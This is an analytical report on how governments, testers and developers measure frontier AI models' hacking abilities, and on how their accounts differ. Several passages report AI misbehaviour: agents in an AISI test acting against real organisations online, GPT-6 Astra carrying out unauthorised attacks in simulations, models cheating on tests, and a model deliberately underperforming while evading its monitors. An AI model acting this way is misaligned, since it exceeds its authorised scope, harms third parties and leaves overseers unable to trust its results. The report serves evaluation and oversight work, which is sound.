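The developer of a closed-weight model decides which version testers receive, how long they have it, which safeguards are off and how much of the model's reasoning they can read. Each kind of limit has weakened published conclusions about hacking ability. In 2026 testers also began to restrict their own tests for safety reasons, and the US government has not published most of its results.

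### Versions, safeguards and hidden reasoning

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview couldn't finish Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial network. That result held only for the checkpoint AISI had received, and by May a newer checkpoint had finished it. Anyone who applied the April result to the model in general would have underestimated the model.

Testing an old checkpoint affects the estimated growth rate less than the estimate of a model's ability. If AISI's version is a month behind the developer's best and time horizons double every 4.7 months, the measured horizon is about 14% too short. If every model AISI tests is a month behind, the measured doubling time is still correct. It would be wrong only if the delay changed, for instance because developers started sharing models earlier in training.

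CAISI tested American models with their filters off but their trained refusals still in place, so some of its scores may be too low. In its July assessment, GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 2.6 percentage points on the browser flaws in ExploitBench. If Opus 4.8 had refused to work on 6% of the flaws and GPT-5.5 had refused none, those refusals would account for about the whole gap. Possible refusals therefore make CAISI's ranking of models this close together uncertain, and its error bars don't cover that uncertainty.

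The comparison with Kimi K3 is more reliable. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards "to reduce refusals", but some refusals may have remained. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks. Any remaining refusals would therefore have lowered only the American scores, so the true American lead could be larger than reported but is unlikely to be smaller.

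Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but developers don't always let testers read all of it. AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 when it searched its hacking tests for cheating. A model may write that it has found a way around the task, and reviewers who can't see this have to infer it from the model's commands. AISI's belief that none of its published results includes a successful cheat is therefore less secure for these two models. The missing reasoning probably didn't create the difference in cheating rates between companies, because it would more likely cause AISI to miss attempts than to overcount them, and both models had higher rates than Anthropic's.

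Hidden reasoning also makes failures harder to interpret. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has compared ten methods for detecting it. The written reasoning is one of the few places where a tester might see whether a model can't solve a task or isn't trying.

### Hosting, time and missing models

CAISI based its overall hacking rating for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench alone because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the July tests of the model. CAISI's ratings for the other models also use tasks from other areas of hacking.

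The choice of tasks can distort a rating, as can having fewer of them. If we treat each benchmark as one big task, GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.8 is only about 20 points on CAISI's scale for ExploitBench, but about 160 for the CTF-Archive puzzles. A rating based on browser flaws alone would have made the two models look nearly identical. Kimi K3's rating is probably too low, since it trailed the American models most in building exploits.

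Short access to a model mostly weakens findings that it can't do something. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardened network, Zero Energy, over four days, which was enough because the model succeeded on every attempt. Testers can run many attempts at once, but that doesn't make any single attempt finish sooner. GPT-6 Astra's median solve took 42.6 hours, so a model that needed a week to solve a harder network would look incapable in a four-day test. Testers also need time to read the records and check for cheating.

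There is no agreed minimum level of access for outside evaluators. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for them to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. The British defence think tank RUSI found in *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026) that access varies enormously between countries, companies and individual agreements, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. Two testers who report on the same model may therefore have examined it under quite different conditions.

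Some models are missing from comparisons. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three models on Zero Energy, all from OpenAI. AISI added Claude Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro a week later, but has published no Zero Energy result for any Anthropic model released since June or for any Google model. We therefore can't tell from these results whether OpenAI was ahead of its competitors in November.

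Leaving out a model distorts the frontier trend only if that model would have been among the best. AISI wrote in 2024 that it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art, a sensible use of limited time. But a tester that can't get the leading model in time will underestimate the frontier.

Developers can also withdraw access. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* reports that Anthropic "paused external cyber evaluations of pre-release models" in 2026. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic later resumed them with new controls, including checks that a test environment is isolated and software that can stop a test before the model takes a forbidden action. It is unclear whether the pause explains any of the gaps in AISI's results.

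### What a test without the internet can't show

In late July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's hacking tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). AISI stopped the test, which had been comparing two simulated networks using seven models, and temporarily cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. It then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations.

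On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. It had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and changed how it designs them. The National Cyber Security Centre supported the work.

The pause coincided with a gap in the public record. AISI's blog lists no new measurements of hacking ability between the Kimi K3 assessment on 23 July and late October. AISI published a study of GPT-6 Astra in September, but it was about whether the model would attack without permission, not how well it could attack. At the growth rate AISI usually reports, time horizons would have lengthened by more than half in those three months.

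According to OpenAI, Irregular also paused some of its tests after a configuration error let OpenAI's models reach the public internet.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access because real attackers have it and the agents needed to download tools. It now requires a specific justification each time it allows access. The Zero Energy tests ran without internet access, which leaves out several parts of a real attack.

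| Part of an attack | Can an offline test measure it? |
|---|---|
| Breaking into machines and moving between them | Yes |
| Choosing and using tools | Only tools the tester has supplied or the model builds |
| Exploiting a recently published flaw | Only if the tester supplies the details |
| Researching a company and its staff | Only if the tester creates a fictional public record |
| Tricking people into giving access | Only if people or software play the staff |
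| Renting servers and hiding where the attack comes from | Only in a simulated internet |

Recently published flaws probably matter most for judging how dangerous a model is to ordinary companies. A model's training ends some time before its release, so its training data doesn't cover the newest flaws, and it has to look them up. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, for example, started from fixes that the browser's developers had just published. An offline test would miss this ability unless the tester copied the fixes into it.

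Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled internet access during tests is sometimes critical, because without it "threat scenarios lose fidelity". Irregular sells such tests, so it has an interest in keeping them realistic, but AISI had given much the same reason for allowing access. A simulated internet could restore some realism, but the tester would have to build it, and the model could find only what the tester had thought to include.

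Cutting off internet access also makes it harder to compare results from before and after the change. AISI describes open internet access as standard in its cyber testing up to July. If models had that access when they attacked The Last Ones in the spring, the later models faced both a harder network and fewer resources on Zero Energy, so comparing results across the two ranges understates their progress. This doesn't affect the comparison between the three OpenAI models, since AISI tested all of them offline.

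A model without internet access can't look up a walkthrough, as GPT-5 did on some Cybench puzzles. Offline successes are therefore better evidence of a model's own skill, even if they are worse evidence of what an attacker could do with it.

### Who tests hacking ability under the US rules?

President Trump set out the current US policy in his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' advanced hacking abilities. They also had to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

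The order doesn't mention CAISI, and it lists CAISI's parent body, NIST, only among the offices that the three lead agencies must consult. CAISI may still carry out some of the tests, since it has its own agreements with developers.

The agencies must share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order neither requires nor forbids them to publish results. But the process is classified, so outsiders would probably not learn which tasks a model attempted or what score would make it a covered frontier model.

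Participation is voluntary. Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other "trusted partners", which receive it early to improve their security. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval. In the spring, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the administration was considering mandatory reviews of all new models. Thirty days would be much longer than the four days AISI spent testing GPT-6.2 Astra, but a developer can offer less time or none.

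The order also called for a voluntary framework setting out the details of these arrangements. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework, but it didn't release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also wouldn't say who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

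The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government handed over 132 pages in September, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government has since declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

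The order is public, but the framework is not. We know who is responsible for the classified process and who decides which models it covers, but not who runs the tests in practice, which companies take part, or whether the framework allows any results to be published.

### More than 40 evaluations, about ten reports

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026. It has published only around ten assessments of individual models, including the two joint reports from 2024 and everything it has released since May. Even if all of those were among the 40, about three-quarters of the evaluations would be unpublished. The comparison is rough because CAISI may count several tests of one model as separate evaluations, and because some of the models were unreleased and may never come out.

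All the assessments CAISI has published since its 2025 reorganisation are of Chinese models, and they include American models' scores only for comparison. When CAISI leaves the American models unnamed, as it did in the Kimi K3 assessment, outsiders can't use the scores to measure progress from one American model to the next.

*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in June that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. CAISI still published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in September. Perhaps the instruction applied only to American models, or the administration made exceptions for Chinese ones.

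By November, CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that officials at the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. This isn't evidence that anyone has altered a result, but outsiders can't check unpublished results.

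Because of limits on access, there is no second government measurement of the newest models for tracking the growth of hacking ability. AISI found that OpenAI's Astra models could take over a hardened network, which is the most striking government result of late 2026, and CAISI has published nothing that would confirm or contradict it.

### The cases for secrecy and for publication

The case for withholding results is strongest when they could help an attacker. A detailed report might describe an unpatched flaw or the method a model used to exploit it. Government testers may also draw on secret knowledge of real attacks. In 2024, AISI said that one advantage of state testing is that state bodies can build national security information into their evaluations. They couldn't publish such a test without revealing that information.

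Secrecy also protects the test by keeping its tasks out of models' training data. Developers have commercial reasons to keep unreleased models confidential. The June order promises them confidentiality and protection of their intellectual property. Without these protections, they might not volunteer their models.

RUSI's work supports strict control over who can reach an unreleased model, because spies or criminals could exploit a tester's access. This risk is a reason for testing organisations to improve their security, but it has little relevance to whether they should publish a score once the model is on sale.

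The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the government publishes AISI's results to improve public understanding and give government, industry and researchers a shared body of evidence. When the National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results, for example, British organisations could read the evidence behind its warning themselves.

Publication also helps people find mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the US arrangement because the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. Errors are common even in careful work. Several CVE-Bench tasks, for example, needed correction, and a similar fault in a classified benchmark could last much longer.

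The Federation proposes a compromise in which government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would check the assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. Their checks would probably catch many errors without exposing secrets, but they would add some delay, and companies and the public still wouldn't learn how quickly hacking ability is growing.

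Security seems a convincing reason to withhold tasks, exploit code and unreleased models, but a much weaker reason to withhold overall scores. A published score might still help a criminal choose a model, but that risk is greatest for open-weight models, and CAISI has kept publishing on those. AISI keeps many of its tasks private while reporting success rates, costs and known faults in its tests. CAISI could similarly publish the slope of its American trend line without revealing any of its tasks.

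## Do the developers' own accounts agree?

AI developers also test their own models for hacking ability and publish some of the results in system cards and blog posts. Developers and outside testers mostly agree about which models are stronger. They agree less about whether the best models can break into the most heavily protected systems, and no outside tester has published a check of some of the developers' boldest claims.

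Developers also use their results differently, mainly to decide whether a new model has reached a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards, whereas AISI and CAISI track how ability changes from model to model.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI draws its lines in the Preparedness Framework, a policy it first published in December 2023. For hacking ability, the Critical level is above the High level. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

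- **Exploits:** without human help, it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems".
- **Whole attacks:** it can devise new attack strategies and carry them out from start to finish "against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal".

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra and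 the companion model GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical.

OpenAI attributed the change between August and September to more evidence and further tests. The date of a new rating therefore shows when a developer became confident about a model, which may be some time after the model gained the ability.

Most of the evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concerns exploits. In the most demanding test, OpenAI asked Astra to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system, and to use them to take control. Security experts supervised but couldn't give the model ideas or steer its research. Astra had the source code, web access, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents (additional AI agents that can each work on part of a job).

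Astra took 29 hours to build an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system test, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra can defeat well-protected software, but one browser and one operating system may not count as "many" systems. OpenAI also reports that Astra solved 10 of 22 challenges in software similar to what OpenAI uses internally, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. However, OpenAI adds further layers of protection around such software, so breaking it is only part of breaking into a hardened system.

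### AISI and Irregular tested different conditions

AISI's results on Zero Energy, its hardened simulated network, mainly concern OpenAI's condition about whole attacks. According to Constantin, AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical. The test matches much of the definition, since AISI gave the models only a goal and they did original research to reach it. It matches "from start to finish" least well, because a set-up error gave the models a foothold and no security team tried to stop them.

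Irregular's FrontierCyber tests mainly concern the condition about exploits, because they use real products with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found zero-days in several of the products. On an up-to-date mobile device, for example, it found that an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

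Irregular's finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of the browser attack. Astra broke into a browser's JavaScript engine in Irregular's test, where the sandbox was switched off, but in OpenAI's test it also escaped the sandbox. OpenAI gave Astra web access and dozens of subagents, while Irregular tested it without public internet access, which may explain why it did more in OpenAI's test. The browsers may also have been different, since neither company names the one it used.

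Irregular's negative result also rests partly on a small sample. Astra solved none of the FrontierCyber challenges that Irregular labels Elite, but OpenAI says there were only seven. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving each would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

The Critical rating could be right even if GPT-6 Astra can't yet exploit many hardened systems, because meeting either condition is enough. But OpenAI based the rating largely on evidence about exploits, and AISI published its Zero Energy results, which cover whole attacks, three months later.

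Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "hardened". OpenAI used the word for software with its normal public protections. AISI used it for a network that followed many good practices but lacked some security updates and one Windows protection. Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened", though its browser example suggests it would expect the sandbox to be on.

Developers have reached little agreement on what counts as a security "best practice", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The forum represents AI companies, and its report lists several of their thresholds. One of Meta's requires a model to take over a well-protected network of corporate scale, and Meta gives "fully patched" as an example of that protection. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and wasn't fully patched. AISI's result could therefore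 support a Critical rating at OpenAI without meeting Meta's threshold.

OpenAI's rating and AISI's tests agree more clearly about GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rated the model High rather than Critical, and in AISI's tests the model failed every attempt on Zero Energy.

### A perfect score that OpenAI distrusts

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of 41 known browser flaws that CAISI also uses. In CAISI and AISI's July assessment, the strongest American models averaged 76.2%. OpenAI scores the test more generously than a simple average would, so the gap between those figures isn't a reliable measure of progress.

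OpenAI gives a model five attempts at each flaw and combines the results. A single attempt that reaches arbitrary code execution, the top step, earns full marks for that flaw. Suppose a model reaches the top step once and captures half of the 16 flags in each of its other four attempts. OpenAI would score this as 100%, but the average over the five attempts would be 60%.

OpenAI thinks the result may be inflated because Astra had learned about old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw from a later year and used that one to take control. Recalling and using a known flaw is a real hacking skill, but it isn't the one the task was meant to test.

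OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The drop from 100% probably overstates the effect of memory. OpenAI describes the new results as rates of arbitrary code execution, so partial progress may not count. Also, 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8, which suggests that the score is an average over several attempts rather than the best of five.

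The new test is still better evidence of Astra's ability than the perfect score. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text, and found and used two zero-days during the test. CAISI has published no ExploitBench score for either Astra model, so there is no outside result to compare with OpenAI's.

### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview as an unusually serious hacking risk and at first released it only to critical industry partners, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*. AISI's first tests supported Anthropic's claim about the model's hacking ability, since Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. Later that month, AISI found that GPT-5.5 performed at a similar level.

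Developments Today took the GPT-5.5 result as a sign that Mythos Preview was less exceptional than Anthropic had suggested. That is fair as a comparison between companies, but it doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, because a second model with similar abilities doesn't make the first one less capable. CAISI later found that Mythos Preview was still well ahead of GPT-5.5 at exploiting browser flaws.

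Anthropic also published scores for several of its models on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks. Readers can compare these scores with CAISI's results by calculating how much higher Mythos Preview's odds of success were than Claude Opus 4.8's.

| Test | Who published the scores | Mythos Preview's odds relative to Opus 4.8's |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | Anthropic | 2.1 times |
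| ExploitBench | CAISI | 2.2 times |
| CTF-Archive | CAISI | 2.0 times |

Such close agreement is partly luck, because CyScenarioBench has only ten scenarios and the three tests measure different skills. But nothing in the results suggests that Anthropic's figures overstate the difference between its own models.

Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, released in June, scored modestly higher than Mythos Preview on CyScenarioBench. GPT-6 Astra later scored much higher than both. GPT-6 Astra also did better than Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. AISI's first results on the Zero Energy network, published on 1 December, covered only OpenAI's models. A week later, in a comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had failed all 12 of its attempts on that network. AISI doesn't appear to have published results for both Mythos models on the same network, so Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5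 improved on its predecessor lacks a direct government check.

Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview found thousands of software flaws is harder to assess, because the company was also paying for a large search.

Outside tests also cover only part of the threshold Anthropic uses for hacking risk. The Frontier Model Forum quotes it as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Anthropic's examples include chains of new zero-day exploits, complex malware and large network intrusions that are hard to detect. AISI's published ranges have had no people watching for intruders, so they can't show whether a Mythos model could carry out a large intrusion that is hard to detect.

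### Google has few results to compare

Google DeepMind bases its threshold on the harm a model could do. In the Frontier Model Forum's list, a model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" if it would help attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A hacking test can provide only part of the evidence for such harm. Google DeepMind would also have to estimate how many people would misuse the model, how much it would help them and how much damage they would do.

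Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored zero on CyScenarioBench, which is consistent with Irregular's statement that no publicly evaluated model had solved any part of that test by the end of 2025. This agreement is weak confirmation because Irregular designed the test and may have based its statement partly on Google's score. The score is also little evidence of what Gemini 4, Google's current model, can do.

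Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a dedicated assessment of a Gemini model's hacking ability. CAISI has been able to test Google's unreleased models since May 2026, so it may have unpublished results. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether Google's models are worse at hacking than OpenAI's and Anthropic's or just less well documented.

### Z.ai's claims about coding

Z.ai called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding tests and placed its coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models use similar numbers of tokens.

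CAISI thought the claim about open models was probably right, if "coding" includes both software engineering and hacking. It disagreed with Z.ai about how GLM-5.2 compared with Anthropic's models. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6, which is older than the two models Z.ai had named.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
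|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private) | 41.7% ± 4.5 | 60.7% ± 4.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75.3% ± 2.0 | 87.1% ± 1.5 |

Both gaps are more than three times their combined standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. GLM-5.2 was well behind on both a private test and SWE-Bench Verified, which is public. Z.ai may have based its claim on public tests whose answers GLM-5.2 had seen in training, but that would explain only the poor result on the private test. Different tests, scaffolds and budgets probably also explain some of the disagreement.

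Z.ai published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2, so the public evidence comes from outside testers. AISI and CAISI both found it close to Opus 4.6 at hacking. Anyone who judged the model's hacking ability by Z.ai's claim about its coding would have overestimated it.

### Where the accounts agree

| Developer's claim | Outside evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol is High, not Critical | AISI: failed every attempt on Zero Energy | Agreement |
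| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are Critical | AISI: both took over Zero Energy in every completed run | Agreement on whole attacks, with no defenders present |
| GPT-6 Astra can exploit hardened software | Irregular: zero-days, but no success against fully hardened targets | Partial disagreement |
| GPT-6 Astra broke a public browser release and an operating system | None published | No outside evidence |
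| GPT-6.2 Sol is Critical | No AISI or CAISI result | No outside evidence |
| Mythos Preview is an unusual hacking risk | AISI: first to finish The Last Ones, but GPT-5.5 soon came close | Agreement on ability, not on how unusual it was |
| Mythos 5 is better than Mythos Preview | AISI: no results for both on the same network | No direct check |
| Gemini 3 Pro solved none of CyScenarioBench | Irregular: nor had any other publicly evaluated model by the end of 2025 | Weak agreement |
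| GLM-5.2 is the strongest open model for coding | CAISI: probably | Agreement |
| GLM-5.2 codes at about the level of Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | CAISI: below Opus 4.6 on a private test | Disagreement |

The most worrying claim, that a model can independently break into a fully protected browser, is among those without outside evidence. OpenAI withheld the products' names and the technical details because some systems may still be vulnerable. That is a good reason, but outsiders cannot repeat the attacks without this information. The maintainers of the browser and operating system could confirm the flaws, because OpenAI reported its findings to them.

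### Why the accounts differ

The choice of tasks matters most. The Frontier Model Forum found that nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as an important threshold. The governments' published tests measure little of this ability. ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw, capture-the-flag puzzles contain planted flaws, and Zero Energy tests an attack on a whole network. FrontierCyber comes closer, but Irregular works for the developers whose models it tests.

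Some companies' thresholds also depend on how much a model would help a person. Amazon's, for example, depends on whether AI would let a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. AISI tested only what the Astra models could do on their own, so its results can't show whether the models have crossed a threshold like Amazon's.

The number of attempts allowed can change how large an improvement looks. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that with four tries at each challenge, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7% of 262 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2%. The odds of success within four tries therefore rose more than 50-fold. If every challenge were equally hard and every attempt independent, the single-attempt success rates would be about 25% and 70%, and the odds would have risen only about sevenfold.

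That is still a larger gain than the 3.5-fold increase in the odds on Irregular's FrontierCyber. The tests measure different skills, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI exaggerated. But a developer that replaces tests once models master them can choose new ones that show a large difference between its latest models.

Results can also disagree because they describe different versions or configurations of a model, even if each result is accurate. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it originally released. The ExploitBench results in OpenAI's September post are for Astra with the access OpenAI gives approved defenders, not the standard public configuration. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off.

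A rating can also hide a trend. If a company set its threshold at a time horizon of 20 hours, models with horizons of 19 and 21 hours would get different ratings, but models with horizons of 21 and 200 hours would get the same one. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are both rated Critical, for instance, although the newer model solved Zero Energy much faster. Ratings are useful for deciding on safeguards, but they can't be used to check a doubling time.

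### How independent are the outside tests?

Developers control early access to closed-weight models, and some also pay the tester. A tester that depends on this cooperation might hold back criticism to keep its access.

Irregular responds that cooperation allows more thorough testing, and it credits OpenAI's commitment to testing and security for "the depth of evaluation we were able to conduct". This is reasonable, since without OpenAI's help an outsider would have had to test GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards in place, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. OpenAI did include Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets in its own system card, even though it fits poorly with the Critical rating.

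A developer might want either a low or a high result from a tester. The Critical rating led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and restrict access to its most advanced hacking abilities. A low result would have avoided the delays and restrictions, but a high result also advertises the model's power to security companies and governments.

To protect its independence, METR refuses money from AI companies, although it accepts access and free use of their models. AISI is publicly funded but relies on developers' voluntary cooperation for early access. The best evidence of AISI's independence is that it has published findings that a developer would probably not have liked.

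When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In one of OpenAI's tests, Sol tried to attack forbidden systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. But on 28 September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than Sol or GPT-5.5 in the institute's simulations.

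Both results could be right, because the two organisations used different scenarios. They also concern what the model chooses to do, not how well it can hack. But in this case, at least, AISI kept its access after criticising OpenAI. It contradicted one of the company's main safety claims within a month of the launch, and six weeks later it was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before that model's release.

The public saw AISI's findings on both Astra models only after OpenAI had released the models. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI has since called on governments to strengthen public bodies so that they can test models before release and support independent assessments. More staff and money would help those bodies, but they would still depend on developers' goodwill if early access remained voluntary.

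A developer's influence on a test, like testers' short access to a model, mainly weakens findings that the model can't do something. OpenAI couldn't easily have made GPT-6.2 Astra appear to break into a private network that AISI had designed. But a developer that wanted its model to look safer could more easily supply a weaker version or limit the testing time.

A failed test could also be misleading because the model failed on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this without its monitors noticing when testers pushed it to evade them. OpenAI doesn't report that Astra did this in its hacking tests.

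CAISI didn't need Z.ai's cooperation to test GLM-5.2, because it could download the weights. It has a different conflict of interest: it is part of a government that wants American AI companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, so a sceptic might suspect that it had set up the Chinese model badly. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings and checked its setup by reproducing the company's own scores on two public tests of science and mathematics. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat CAISI's public tests on the same weights, but testing the versions of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra that AISI used requires OpenAI's agreement.
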